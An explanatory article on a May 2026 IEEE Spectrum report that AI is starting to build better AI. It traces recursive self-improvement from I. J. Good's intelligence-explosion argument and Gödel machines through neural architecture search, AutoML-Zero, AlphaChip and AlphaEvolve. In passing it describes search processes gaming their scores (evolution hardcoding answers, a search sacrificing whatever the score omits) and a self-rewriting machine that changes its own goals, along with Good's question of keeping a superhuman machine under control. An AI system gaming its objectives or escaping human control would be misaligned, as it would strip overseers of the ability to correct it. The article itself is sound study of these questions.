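# IEEE Spectrum's May 2026 report that AI is starting to build better AI

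## What IEEE Spectrum reported in May 2026

IEEE Spectrum, the magazine of the engineers' society IEEE, published *AI Is Starting to Build Better AI* by the technology writer Matthew Hutson on 7 May 2026. The article is about recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which an AI system improves itself or its successor, and the improved system is then better at making the next improvement. Hutson asks how much of this process is already under way. The mathematician I. J. Good predicted in 1966 that machines able to design better machines would bring about an "intelligence explosion".

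Hutson reports that AI does much of the work of building better AI. AI systems write code for their successors, search for better algorithms and help design computer chips. People still hold some of the most important roles. They set the goals, define success and decide which changes to keep. Hutson therefore treats self-improvement as a matter of degree. According to the article's subtitle, it "is emerging, but humans are still in the loop".

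### Networks, models and agents

Most of the systems in the article are neural networks or programs built around them. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, applies a fixed non-linear function to the sum, and passes the result to the next layer. The network's architecture is its layout, including how many layers it has, how wide they are, and how they connect. A person or a program has to choose the architecture before training starts.

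Training sets the weights. A training program feeds the network examples, measures how far its outputs lie from the desired ones, and works out for each weight whether a slightly higher or lower value would reduce the error. Then it moves every weight a little in the helpful direction:

new weight = old weight − step size × (rate at which the error rises with that weight)

Repeating this tuning enough times turns a network that produces noise into one that plays Go or translates Turkish. The machine has improved itself in a weak sense, and Hutson counts such automatic tuning among the stepping-stones to RSI. But the tuning procedure stays as its designers wrote it, and learning to play Go doesn't make a network better at training other networks to play it.

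That starts to change with large language models. A large language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text and code to produce text and code. Developers first train it to predict the next word or word fragment, then train it further, for instance on programming problems where a test can check the answer. GPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok are families of such models. Much of AI research is writing code, so a model that writes good code can help build the next model.

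A language model contributes much more as a coding agent, with tools that let it read, write, run and correct code over many steps. An agent can run its program, read the error message, change a few lines and run it again, for hours if necessary, whereas a bare model answers once. Engineers use the term "harness" for the ordinary software that passes files to the model and carries out its commands. The harness is separate from the neural network inside it.

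Compute is the computing power used to train models, run them and test research ideas. The largest training runs occupy many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, so a laboratory with more ideas than it has the chips to test must choose which to try. It would still have to choose if a machine could produce ideas at almost no cost.

An evolutionary algorithm is a search that keeps a population of candidate solutions, varies them, scores them and builds on the better ones. Suppose the candidates are short programs for assigning jobs to the machines in a data center. The algorithm alters some of the best programs so far, runs the altered versions on sample jobs and records how much capacity each one wastes. Those that perform well join the population, and the next round builds on them. After thousands of rounds, the best program may be much better than any of the starting programs,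 without anyone needing to understand why any single change helped.

A search like this can go wrong if the population fills up with near-copies of one decent solution, so practical versions preserve variety. It can also go wrong if the score leaves out something its designer cares about, because the search will then sacrifice it. The source of the variation also matters a lot, because a random edit usually breaks a program. In AlphaEvolve, the evolutionary coding agent that Google DeepMind announced in 2025, a language model makes the edits instead. It takes some of the better programs and, as *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) puts it, "'mutates' them to create new candidate solutions". A model trained on human code will at least tend to make the sort of change a programmer might try.

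### What counts as recursive self-improvement

"RSI means many things to many people," Hutson writes of recursive self-improvement. He says some use the idea as a bogeyman to win support for regulation, while others use it in their marketing. The loosest definition he gives covers nearly any use of technology to build technology. That is too broad to be of much use, since it would mean chip designers have practised recursive self-improvement for decades by designing new chips on computers that contain old ones.

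The strictest definition requires a system to improve its own improvement process as well as its outputs. Such a system comes up with ideas, evaluates the results and modifies its own methods without any human direction. Hutson judges that many of today's systems fall short of that.

Later accounts in 2026 mostly use fairly strict definitions of RSI, though not all the same one. Scribner (2026), in the Axios article *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, defines it as the ability of a model to build better versions of itself "without human guidance". The British government's AI Security Institute, in its *Technical primer* of November 2026, keeps the term for full automation, where AI development needs no human intervention. It uses the term AI R&D automation for partial automation, in which companies hand over a growing share of research work while people set priorities and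 judge which results to pursue.

The institute's definition depends on who does the work. Hutson's strict definition adds a condition about what the work changes, and either condition can be met without the other. A laboratory with no people in it could build better and better image generators, but the process wouldn't be recursive if none of them helped design the next. In a laboratory full of people who use each new model to build a successor that is better at AI research, each gain would help produce the next, even with humans directing the work throughout. Anyone who reserves the term for full autonomy has to call this second laboratory something else, even though its progress could speed up a great deal before it became fully autonomous.

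That is a reason to prefer the broader definition at the start of this section, which doesn't depend on how much humans are involved. An intelligence explosion requires more than recursion, because AI would have to accelerate progress so much that years of advances take months or less. A recursive process can still slow down and stop if each improvement is harder to find than the last.

### The improvement loop

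Hutson says people still set goals, define success and decide which changes to keep. Machines have been taking over the two steps in between, and all five steps form a loop.

1. Set the goal: choose the problem to work on.
2. Define success: fix the measure by which a result counts as better.
3. Propose a change.
4. Test it.
5. Decide whether to keep it.

The loop is closed when no step needs a person.

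AlphaEvolve is a convenient first example because it clearly divides the work between person and software. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the process. A programmer sets the goal and defines success by supplying task instructions, a starting program, and an evaluator, which is code that scores candidate programs. The system then works alone. It draws earlier programs and prompts from its store, has language models write modifications, compiles and scores the results, and adds only the top-ranking correct programs back to the store.

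The three automated steps, out of five, may not make up most of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), which covers how people use AlphaEvolve for mathematics, reports that subject-matter experts put "significant effort over many months" into telling the system what they wanted. They had to discover constraints that nobody had written down and find rewards that would steer the search toward valid solutions. Many details of an experiment became clear only when the first results arrived. People therefore return to the human steps repeatedly, and each time the automated search has to wait for them.

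The decision to keep a change can come at two levels. During a run, AlphaEvolve's software selects which programs survive. The second decision is whether to use the winning program outside the run. Google DeepMind (2025) gives the example of an arithmetic circuit for matrix multiplication, the operation that takes up most of a neural network's computing time. AlphaEvolve proposed a rewrite that removed unnecessary bits. After the proposal passed checks that the circuit still worked correctly, Google included it in the design of an upcoming chip. A claim that AI "decides what to keep" could refer to either level, but only the second has consequences outside the experiment.

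The loop can improve a product or the system making the improvements. AlphaEvolve also found a better way to schedule jobs in Google's data centers, which recovers on average 0.7% of the company's worldwide compute, according to Google DeepMind. That is worth a lot of money, and researchers can use the freed capacity for more AI experiments. Hutson makes the general point that each such breakthrough helps scientists make more. But Google can make this particular gain only once, and it doesn't make AlphaEvolve itself better at proposing programs.

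By contrast, the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Hutson had covered for IEEE Spectrum a year earlier, works on a population of coding agents, according to an extract in Slashdot's *AI Improves At Improving Itself Using an Evolutionary Trick*. In each round, the system picks one agent and instructs a language model to make one change that should improve the agent's ability to code. The resulting agent is better at coding, which is the skill the next improvement requires. A person may have set the goal in both systems, so counting automated steps alone would not show this difference.

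### The article's claims

Hutson begins by noting that machine-learning algorithms have long tuned the parameters of programs, and that evolutionary algorithms have long varied and refined designs, including those of other algorithms. Over the past decade, methods known as AutoML have automated parts of structuring, training and evaluating neural networks. Language models extend this trend. OpenAI reported in February 2026 that its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex was instrumental in creating itself, and Anthropic claims that its coding agent, Claude Code, now writes the majority of the company's code. In both cases, people direct and verify the work. AlphaEvolve uses language models to guide the evolution of solutions, and has been applied to neural-network architectures, data-center scheduling and chip design. People choose its problems and how to evaluate its performance. Matej Balog, a computer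 scientist who worked on AlphaEvolve at Google DeepMind, calls the process "very collaborative" and says researchers often learn from what the system finds. He thinks there are now "first demonstrations" that AI can discover algorithms that had escaped human intuition.

Azalia Mirhoseini and Anna Goldie, who co-led Google DeepMind's chip-design system AlphaChip, have founded Ricursive Intelligence to design AI chips with AI. They plan first to help human designers, then to automate the process for companies without their own designers, and finally to use AI recursively to design better chips that train better AI. Goldie says people would still supervise this last phase. Mirhoseini expects design time to fall from one or two years to days. Hutson also reports a researcher's forecast that truly self-improving systems are close, and the results of a survey of 25 AI researchers about the risks.

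### What the retellings changed

Other outlets picked up the article quickly. Semafor ran a short newsletter item, *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026), the next morning, and Singularity Hub included the article in its weekly list of stories on 9 May. The computer scientist Jeff Clune lists it on his laboratory's *Press Coverage* page, alongside older headlines on the same theme, including MIT Technology Review's "AI is learning how to create itself" (2021) and "Five ways that AI is learning to improve itself" (2025). The idea that AI has begun to build AI had therefore been in the news for at least five years. Hutson added that leading AI companies were reporting this about their own main products.

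Semafor's newsletter kept the most important qualification, that humans are still in the loop "for now", but changed other points. Semafor opens by saying that AI laboratories are close to automating their research and development cycle, whereas Hutson had left open how much of the loop was closed. It also states as a present fact that "design cycles are getting shorter". Mirhoseini's remark to Hutson was about chip design cycles, and it was a founder's expectation of what a new company would achieve.

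The largest change is Semafor's statement that new coding models "can debug themselves and optimize their architectures". Hutson reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex helped to debug its training, and that a different system, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, can optimize neural-network architectures. Semafor combines the two and, by writing "their architectures", describes coding models that redesign their own networks, which Hutson doesn't report.

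OpenAI, which made the coding model, says in *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) that its research team used Codex to monitor and debug the training run, track patterns during training, and propose fixes. Codex also built applications that let human researchers see how the new model's behaviour differed from that of earlier ones. The engineering team used it "to optimize and adapt the harness", the software around the model. Improving the harness can make a coding agent noticeably more useful, but it doesn't change the network's architecture.

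AlphaEvolve's work on neural networks is also far from self-redesign. Google DeepMind (2026), a progress report published the same day as Hutson's article, describes one case in which AlphaEvolve helped improve a network that plans the flow of electricity through a power grid. The share of problems for which the network found a workable solution rose from 14% to over 88%. The result is impressive, but the network plays no part in writing AlphaEvolve's next proposal.

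Semafor's clause changes what is being improved from a product to the AI itself, and it leaves out the people involved. Someone who read only the newsletter could reasonably conclude that current coding models were already capable of recursive self-improvement in the strict sense, and that human involvement was a temporary formality.

Semafor is only partly responsible for this. OpenAI introduced GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model that was "instrumental in creating itself", and explained only in the next sentence that "the Codex team used early versions" for the work. In that explanation, people use an early version of the model to help them finish the later one. Hutson repeated the first phrase and described the model as the one helping, adding two sentences later that humans direct and verify. In the newsletter, the claim became that the models were debugging themselves.

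## The idea of a self-improving machine, 1966 to 2017

The phrase "intelligence explosion" comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) predicted that people could use a good enough machine to design a better one, and that an "explosion" would then "clearly occur". Most later writers quote a two-sentence version of the argument from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965).

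This paper appeared in volume 6 of the book series *Advances in Computers*. Hutson and some bibliographies date it to 1966, but many others date it to 1965, the volume's copyright year according to Virginia Tech's reprint of the chapter. Good based the paper on talks he gave in October 1962 and January 1963, the second at an IEEE meeting. He finished a draft in April 1963 and amended it in May 1964.

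### Good's argument

Good's two sentences contain four steps.

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of these intellectual activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

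Step 3 nearly follows from the definition. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that beats every human at all such activities is a better designer than any human. Human designers built the ultraintelligent machine, so a better designer should be able to improve on it. The argument has a small gap, because Good compares the machine with one man at a time, and large teams build computers. A machine could outdo any single engineer and still do worse than the thousands of people who made it. Good could have closed the gap by defining the machine as better than any team.

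Step 4 doesn't follow from the definition, which doesn't fix how much better the next machine will be or how long it will take to design. Machines could keep improving forever without passing a level just above where they started. To get an explosion, Good also needs each improvement to make the next one easier to find, or at least not much harder, but he doesn't state this premise. He comes closest when he says it is "fairly probable" that, if people could build a machine with ordinary human abilities, twice the money would buy an ultraintelligent one. That guess covers only the step up to the first ultraintelligent machine, while the explosion depends on the steps after it.

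The philosopher David Thorstad also questions this step in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, and objects only to the assumption that their intelligence would then keep growing at an accelerating rate through several orders of magnitude. Fast growth often stops. World population, for example, rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known 1960 model projected that it would become infinite by 2026 if the trend continued.

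Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. He was wrong about the timing, and he suggested linking the machine's artificial neurons with tiny radio transmitters. But he expected it to be a very large artificial neural network, trained partly by reward and punishment and highly skilled with language. Until such a machine existed, he thought, the best intellectual feats would perhaps come from people and machines working closely together, which is roughly the situation Hutson describes in 2026. In his most famous line, Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

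### A machine that proves its improvements

Good did not explain how to build such a machine. Nearly forty years later, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a theoretical design. His *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that looks for rewrites, as soon as it has proved that the change is worth making. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who had shown in 1931 how mathematical formulas can refer to themselves.

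The machine needs an exact measure of what counts as better. In Schmidhuber's standard case this is the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life:

utility = expected value of (reward now + reward at the next step + … + reward at the last step)

The starting program has two parts. One part acts in the world, perhaps not very well. The other searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe the hardware, the program's own code, whatever its designers know about the environment, and the utility measure. The searcher produces candidate rewrites together with attempted proofs, until it proves for one of them that

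utility of making this rewrite now > utility of leaving the program as it is

The machine then carries out the rewrite. The right-hand side of the inequality includes the option of continuing to search and finding something better later. A proof therefore shows that switching now is better than waiting, and Schmidhuber concludes that each rewrite is the best available, given the axioms and the way the search began. He doesn't assume that improvements come in small steps, so the machine can't get stuck on a decent design when reaching a much better one takes a large change.

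"Better" here means scoring higher on the utility measure, which may have little to do with intelligence. Schmidhuber gives the example of a world where the greatest reward comes from repeating one simple action as fast as possible. A Gödel machine in that world might delete its proof searcher to save time. It could also change its goals, but only after proving that the new goals are better by the standard of the old ones.

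The trouble is finding the proofs. Gödel had shown that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine must ignore some real improvements however long it searches. The cost of the search matters much more in practice. Schmidhuber's searcher tries out short programs that write proofs, and gives each one a share of its time that shrinks exponentially with the program's length. If the programming language has K instructions, and the right proof-writing program is L instructions long and runs for time t, the search takes up to roughly

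t × K^L

With 10 possible instructions and a program 20 instructions long, K^L is 10^20. If the program takes a millionth of a second to run, the search for it could last about three million years. Computer scientists call K^L a constant because, for a given proof-writing program, it stays the same however hard the theorem is. A Gödel machine could in principle find a proof that justifies speeding up its own search, but it would first have to find that proof using the slow search.

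Useful changes may also be hard to prove useful. People usually find out whether a change in training helps a neural network by making the change and looking at the result. Schmidhuber's machine can record such observations as theorems, but it still has to deduce from them that the change will be beneficial over the rest of its lifetime. He plays this down, arguing that if no proof exists that a rewrite is useful, "then humans cannot do much either". That is hard to accept, since engineers constantly adopt improvements they have only tested. The Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025 keeps the name and still rewrites itself, but it relies on tests instead of proofs.

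### Growing and shrinking returns

The Gödel machine shows that a program can consistently reason about and rewrite itself, but it gives no reason to expect the long run of large improvements that Good's last step requires. In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, debated that step online with the economist Robin Hanson. They disagreed about whether AI systems would be able to improve their own abilities very quickly. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) restated the problem as how much return an AI system gets on each round of investment in itself. The system can invest its thinking in better algorithms or more hardware, which let it think better or faster, and then invest the gain again.

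Yudkowsky borrows k from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of new neutrons that result from one neutron in a pile of uranium. Suppose a machine's first improvement adds 10 points on some scale of ability, and each later improvement adds k times as many points as the one before.

| k | First four gains | Total after 10 rounds | Total after 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 | 20 | 20 |
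| 1 | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 100 | 200 |
| 1.2 | 10, 12, 14.4, 17.3 | 260 | 1,867 |

With k at 0.5 the machine improves itself in every round and gets almost nowhere. All three machines satisfy Good's step 3.

The length of a round matters too. In the first artificial chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. It rose that slowly because a small share of the neutrons came out after a delay, and without them k would have been below 1. If the undelayed neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. An AI system that rewrites its software can start the next round almost at once, but one that needs a new chip factory has to wait years. In Yudkowsky's fastest scenario, the AI therefore makes its early gains from software and existing computers.

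Yudkowsky sets out three cases. In the "intelligence fizzle", k is well below 1 because each equal step in performance takes a multiple of the previous effort, so work w yields only log(w). With base-10 logarithms, 1,000 units of work yield 3 units of improvement. Adding those 3 units to the original work raises the yield to 3.0013, and another round leaves it at 3.0013. In the "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1, as he thinks it is for the world economy, and AI gradually raises the rate of growth. He attributes roughly this view to Hanson. In the "intelligence explosion", k is well above 1 and the rounds are short.

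Yudkowsky favors the explosion, partly because of human evolution. Getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so improvements to the brain don't seem to have become drastically harder. This is some evidence against the fizzle up to the human level, but much weaker evidence about what happens above it. Also, better brains did not make natural selection better at designing brains, and k is supposed to measure that kind of feedback. Later models use a related number, r, which researchers try to estimate from data on research effort.

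### Chollet's objections

François Chollet, the engineer who created the deep-learning library Keras, thought the whole discussion rested on a mistaken view of intelligence. He lists his essay of 27 November 2017 as *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, though its original title used the word "impossibility". Yudkowsky answered it passage by passage nine days later in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

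Chollet denies that there is any such thing as general intelligence. A mind is good at particular problems, in a particular body and environment, and he doubts that a newborn human brain would last more than a few days in the body of an octopus. He supports this with the "no free lunch" theorem, by which no problem-solving method beats random chance across all possible problems. Yudkowsky replies that "all possible problems" includes vast numbers with no pattern in them at all. Take a coin that has come up heads 1,000 times in a row. On the assumption that every sequence of tosses is equally likely, the next toss is still 50–50. A simple rule that Yudkowsky discusses estimates the chance of heads as

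(heads so far + 1) / (tosses so far + 2)

which gives 1,001/1,002. The rule does worse than chance in some imaginary worlds, but in a world with regularities it can learn any fixed bias, and other methods can learn more kinds of pattern than that. Yudkowsky has the better of this exchange. The theorem puts no useful limit on machines, since it would apply equally to people, who do solve a far wider range of problems than octopuses.

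The objection from culture is stronger, and it applies directly to the gap in Good's step 3. Chollet points out that people think with the help of language, books, mathematics and tools built by billions of others. Someone just as gifted 10,000 years ago could have done little with the gift, and people with very high IQs today don't take over the world. Civilization as a whole will create superhuman AI, he writes, "not you, nor me, nor any individual", and he sees no reason why one AI system should then do alone what took a civilization.

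Yudkowsky answers that human minds differ very little compared with how much minds in general might. The smartest chimpanzee can't build a rocket, but that was no reason to conclude that humans would never reach the Moon. His main example is AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory. It started without any record of human games, played against itself for three days, and became far better at Go than any human, though people had been accumulating knowledge of the game for a very long time.

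AlphaGo Zero shows that a machine can sometimes do without the culture, but Go is an unusually favorable case. The rules are fixed, the winner is never in doubt, and a computer can easily play out a game. In the improvement loop, this meant that people had to set the goal and define success only once, and that testing was easy. An AI researcher has to train a network to find out whether a new training method works, and may not be sure afterwards what the result means. Yudkowsky allows that someone could perhaps argue against extending the example from Go to scientific reasoning, but says that to his knowledge nobody had yet done so.

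He also asks why such a machine couldn't "eat the Internet", an idea that is more plausible now that large language models have been trained on text from it. Chollet may be right that intelligence depends on accumulated culture, but a machine can take in much of that culture without growing up among people.

### Does science speed up?

Chollet also argues that recursive self-improvement is nothing new, because science has always used its results to do more science. Yet science advances at a steady pace, he says, because bottlenecks and diminishing returns offset the gains. *The Singularity is not coming* (Chollet, 2012) had first made this argument five years earlier. It noted that the number of scientists had grown about tenfold in 50 years during the twentieth century and that computing power had also grown exponentially, but that physicists didn't understand physics 50 times better in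 1990 than in 1940. In his view, exponentially growing effort had produced only linear progress.

To explain this, he simulated a field with 100 possible discoveries, each with a random value and requiring a random amount of effort. Researchers arrive one after another with the same amount of effort available, and each takes the most valuable set of remaining discoveries that this effort can cover. Over 100 runs, the first researcher contributed 801 points of value on average, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet calls this an exponential decline, but an exponential decline multiplies by the same factor each time, and here the factor is 0.39 and then 0.79. The early researchers' advantage follows almost directly from the setup, in which the pool is limited and they choose first.

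He then supposes that an AI system does the research and uses each discovery to speed up the next. If the discoveries shrink by a constant factor, their total approaches a ceiling, and so does the AI's speed, which depends on that total. Since its speed is limited and the value of each new discovery keeps falling toward zero, its rate of progress falls toward zero too. This is Yudkowsky's fizzle, and it follows from the assumption that discoveries shrink. Chollet adds that progress could be exponential at the start if there are enough big discoveries to make. This is a large concession, because nobody in this debate thinks that growth would go on without limit, and a burst that carried machines far beyond human ability before it faded would be enough to prove Good right.

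In its reply, MIRI broadly accepts that recent scientific progress has been linear. Yudkowsky attributes this to bureaucracy and to the limits of human brains, which can't hold everything a field knows or copy it directly to the next generation. He imagines AI researchers who think 1,000 times faster but run their experiments on ordinary computers, and suggests that progress might then be only 50 times faster because the experiments would hold them back. The 50 is a guess, but only a very severe bottleneck would cancel out the whole speed-up.

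Chollet had also claimed that no complex real-world system grows exponentially by feeding on its own output. Yudkowsky's counterexample is the world economy, which refutes the claim as Chollet put it. But it doesn't support an explosion, because Yudkowsky used the world economy in his 2013 report as the model for the slower case, combustion.

Later data have supported Chollet's premise that discoveries get harder. Thorstad cites research on computer chips, where hardware capacity kept doubling regularly from 1971 to 2014 although research productivity fell by a factor of 18. Far more labor and money made up for the decline. But this can't settle what a self-improving machine would do, because human researchers had to supply the extra effort. AI systems that did the research themselves would supply more effort as they improved, and the outcome would depend on whether their effort grew faster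 than the difficulty.

### No working system and no measurement

No known system in these fifty years did what Good described. Schmidhuber's design was too slow to use. AlphaGo Zero worked, but even Yudkowsky says he wouldn't consider it anything like the self-improving AI he had in mind.

There was no agreed measurement either, so both sides had to argue from data collected for other purposes. Yudkowsky quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who surveyed models of technological acceleration in 2010 and found "a notable lack of models of how an intelligence explosion could occur". Chollet wrote in 2012 that he had no data for his simulation and no time to gather any.

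Computer chess was one of the best-documented cases, but even its data could settle little. According to Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, the ratings of chess programs rose in almost a straight line for more than 30 years, while computing power and the performance of the algorithms grew exponentially. Judged by ratings, these figures suggest shrinking returns. But a player rated 100 points above an opponent is expected to win 64% of the time, and each further 100 points multiplies the odds against the same opponent by about 1.8, so a straight line in ratings is exponential growth in the odds of winning. Whether chess programs had improved steadily or explosively therefore depended on the choice of scale, and neither scale measured how good the programs were at writing better chess programs.

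To test this directly, researchers would measure how much an AI system speeds up work on its successor, then check whether the successor speeds up the next round by more. In 2017 neither Chollet nor Yudkowsky had such a comparison to cite.

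## Learning algorithms that design neural networks and chips, 2016 to 2026

Google already had software that designed neural networks when Chollet and Yudkowsky were arguing in 2017. Zoph and Le had introduced it in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2016). Neural architecture search automatically tries different structures for a neural network and scores each one by how well the trained network performs. Hutson is right that such methods have automated parts of AI design for a decade, but this could happen without starting a loop if the designs didn't improve the next search.

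### A network that designs networks

Zoph and Le's system uses one neural network, the controller, to design others, called child networks. In their main experiment, the child networks classify images, using layers that slide small filters across the image to pick out patterns. For each layer, the controller chooses the filters' height and width (1, 3, 5 or 7 units each) and the number of filters (24, 36, 48 or 64), which gives 64 possible combinations. A child network with 15 layers therefore has 64^15, or about 10^27, possible designs, not counting the choice of which earlier layers feed into each layer.

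The system builds the child and trains it on 45,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. Then it measures the child's accuracy on another 5,000 images. The cube of that accuracy is the controller's reward, and learning from rewards like this is called reinforcement learning. The controller's weights change by

step size × (reward − average of earlier rewards) × (direction that makes this design more likely)

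Suppose earlier children reached about 90% accuracy, for an average reward of 0.73, and a new child reaches 93%, for a reward of 0.80. Because the new reward is above the average, the controller becomes slightly more likely to repeat every choice in that design. Some of those choices may have lowered accuracy while others made up for it. A single reward can't show which choices helped, so the controller needs thousands of children to learn which ones do.

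Zoph and Le trained 12,800 candidate networks, 800 at a time, on 800 graphics chips (GPUs). *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2017) gives the duration as 28 days, while the survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2023) gives two weeks. Each network therefore needed roughly one or two days on one GPU, and the whole search needed between 30 and 61 GPU-years.

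The best network from the search misclassified 3.65% of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images. Zoph and Le compare it with a hand-designed DenseNet that got 3.74% wrong, a difference of nine images. Another DenseNet, which used a parameter-saving technique that the search didn't, beat both at 3.46%. Zoph and Le also made some of the design choices themselves. They fixed the positions of two layers that shrink the image, and after the search they added 40 filters to every layer, which cut the error from 4.47% to 3.65%.

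In the 2017 paper, Zoph and colleagues switched from searching for whole networks to searching for a cell, a small group of operations, and made the network by stacking copies of it. A cell has five blocks. For each block, the controller picks two inputs, an operation to apply to each (from a list of 13), and one of two ways to combine the results. The same cell works for images of any size, so the researchers could search on CIFAR-10 and then stack more copies for ImageNet, a much larger collection of bigger photographs. The search took 500 GPUs four days.

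The result, NASNet, classified 82.7% of ImageNet's test images correctly, 1.2 percentage points better than the best published human design, with 28% less computation. One unpublished human design had also reached 82.7%, but with about 1.8 times as much computation. On CIFAR-10, the largest NASNet had an error of 2.40%, against 2.56% for the best hand-designed network. Both networks were trained with cutout, a human-invented technique that blanks out part of each training image. Without cutout, the hand-designed network had the lower error, 2.86% against 2.97%.

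By 2017 a machine could match or slightly beat expert designers at a task they had worked on for years. How much the controller's learning contributed is less clear. Zoph and colleagues also tried random search, which picks each option with equal probability and learns nothing. The learned controller's best network was a little over one percentage point more accurate than random search's best, a smaller gap than in 2016. They suggested that random search did reasonably well because the search space was so well designed.

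Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, tested this more carefully by combining random search with early stopping, which drops weak candidates before they finish training. This reached an error of 2.85% on CIFAR-10, compared with a published 2.89% for ENAS, a leading search method. Another method, DARTS, still beat random search, but by less than earlier comparisons had suggested. Li and Talwalkar also examined 12 recent conference papers that introduced new search methods, and none provided everything needed to reproduce the results exactly.

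### Evolving the whole learning algorithm

Random search did well because people had filled the search space with good designs. In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) removed most of that human input and searched for entire learning algorithms.

In their system, a learning algorithm is a short program with three parts. "Setup" prepares the memory, "Predict" turns an example into an answer, and "Learn" changes the memory once the right answer is known. The programs use 65 mathematical operations that people typically learn by high school, such as multiplying a list of numbers by a single number. The system provides no ready-made layers or training rule.

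The search is an evolutionary algorithm that starts from empty programs. In each cycle it discards the oldest program, draws ten others at random and copies the best of them. It then usually changes the copy by adding or removing an instruction, replacing one of the three parts with random instructions, or altering what an instruction reads or writes. The test tasks are so small that one processor core evaluates 2,000 to 10,000 programs a second. The main experiments used 10,000 processes.

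When fitting simple linear data, only about one random program in 10 million was good enough, and evolution was five times as efficient as random search. On data produced by a small neural network, random search found nothing, but evolution found a two-layer network together with backpropagation, the standard way of working out how each weight affects the error. Real and colleagues had made this easier by allowing only the operations that such a network needs. When they scored programs on a single task, evolution wrote the correct weights straight into the program, so the program had nothing to learn. Evolution produced a learning rule only when each program had to handle many tasks, for example 100.

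With the full list of operations, the evolved programs beat a hand-designed two-layer network in 13 of 20 experiments. The best one was 84.06% accurate at telling two CIFAR-10 classes apart, against 82.22% for the hand-designed network. This is impressive for a search that started from nothing, but NASNet had reached 97.6% on the much harder task of sorting images into all ten classes. The search space had no way to express sliding filters, and evolution had to discover each layer of a network separately. Researchers already knew the tricks that made the best program work, such as averaging weights and adding noise.

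The idea is much older than the decade Hutson describes. Real and colleagues cite work from 1994 in which researchers evolved a learning rule for a network of four neurons.

### Why no loop started

People set the goal and defined success, as they later did with AlphaEvolve. They also chose the search space, which limited what the machine could propose. Zoph and colleagues picked their 13 operations because these were common in the research literature, and they laid out the network around the cell by hand.

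The bigger obstacle to recursive self-improvement was that the searches produced image classifiers, and a better image classifier is no better at designing networks. Real and colleagues say they "dropped the self-reflexivity requirement" of earlier research, which had looked for programs that improve themselves.

Zoph and Le also used their method to design a recurrent cell, the repeating unit in networks that process sequences, and it predicted English text better than the widely used LSTM cell. Their controller was a recurrent network built from LSTM cells, so they could have rebuilt it with the new cell and searched again, which would have been a small case of recursive self-improvement. But the controller in the 2017 paper was still an LSTM. The new cell probably wouldn't have helped much, because nearly all the computing time went into training the child networks, and choosing designs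 at random worked almost as well as using a trained controller.

Real and colleagues note that comparable architecture search experiments went from needing hundreds of GPUs to needing one in only two years. Researchers designed better search spaces and let candidates share weights instead of training each one from scratch. In Yudkowsky's terms, k was close to zero, because one finished search contributed almost nothing to the next.

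### Placing the parts of a chip

AI chips looked like a more promising route, since faster chips speed up nearly all AI research. *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2021), published in *Nature*, applied reinforcement learning to floorplanning, which means deciding where the parts of a chip go. Le was again a co-author. Google later named the method AlphaChip.

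A chip consists of dozens of blocks, such as a memory controller or an arithmetic unit. Each block contains some large components called macros, mostly memories, and many tiny logic gates called standard cells, all connected by wires. Signals take longer and use more power when connected parts are far apart, but packing the parts too closely may leave no room for the wires. Mirhoseini and colleagues write that human designers revise a layout for months and wait up to 72 hours for design software to evaluate each attempt.

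AlphaChip divides the block into a grid and places one macro at a time, choosing only from positions that break no hard rules. When all the macros are in place, an older method adds clusters of standard cells. The program then works out a single reward for the whole layout:

reward = −wire length − 0.01 × congestion − 0.01 × density

All the earlier moves earn zero. The formula is a quick substitute for the full evaluation, which would be far too slow to run after every attempt. There are more than 10^2,500 ways to place 1,000 clusters on 1,000 grid squares, compared with about 10^360 possible positions in Go.

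Unlike Zoph and Le's controller, which began each search with random weights, AlphaChip can reuse what it learned from earlier blocks. Mirhoseini and colleagues trained it on 20 blocks for 48 hours, then gave it up to six hours to adapt to each new block. After 12 hours on a new block, the pre-trained version had better layouts than a version without pre-training had after 24. AlphaChip therefore gets better at placing blocks as it places more of them, but this improvement isn't recursive because it doesn't improve the way AlphaChip learns.

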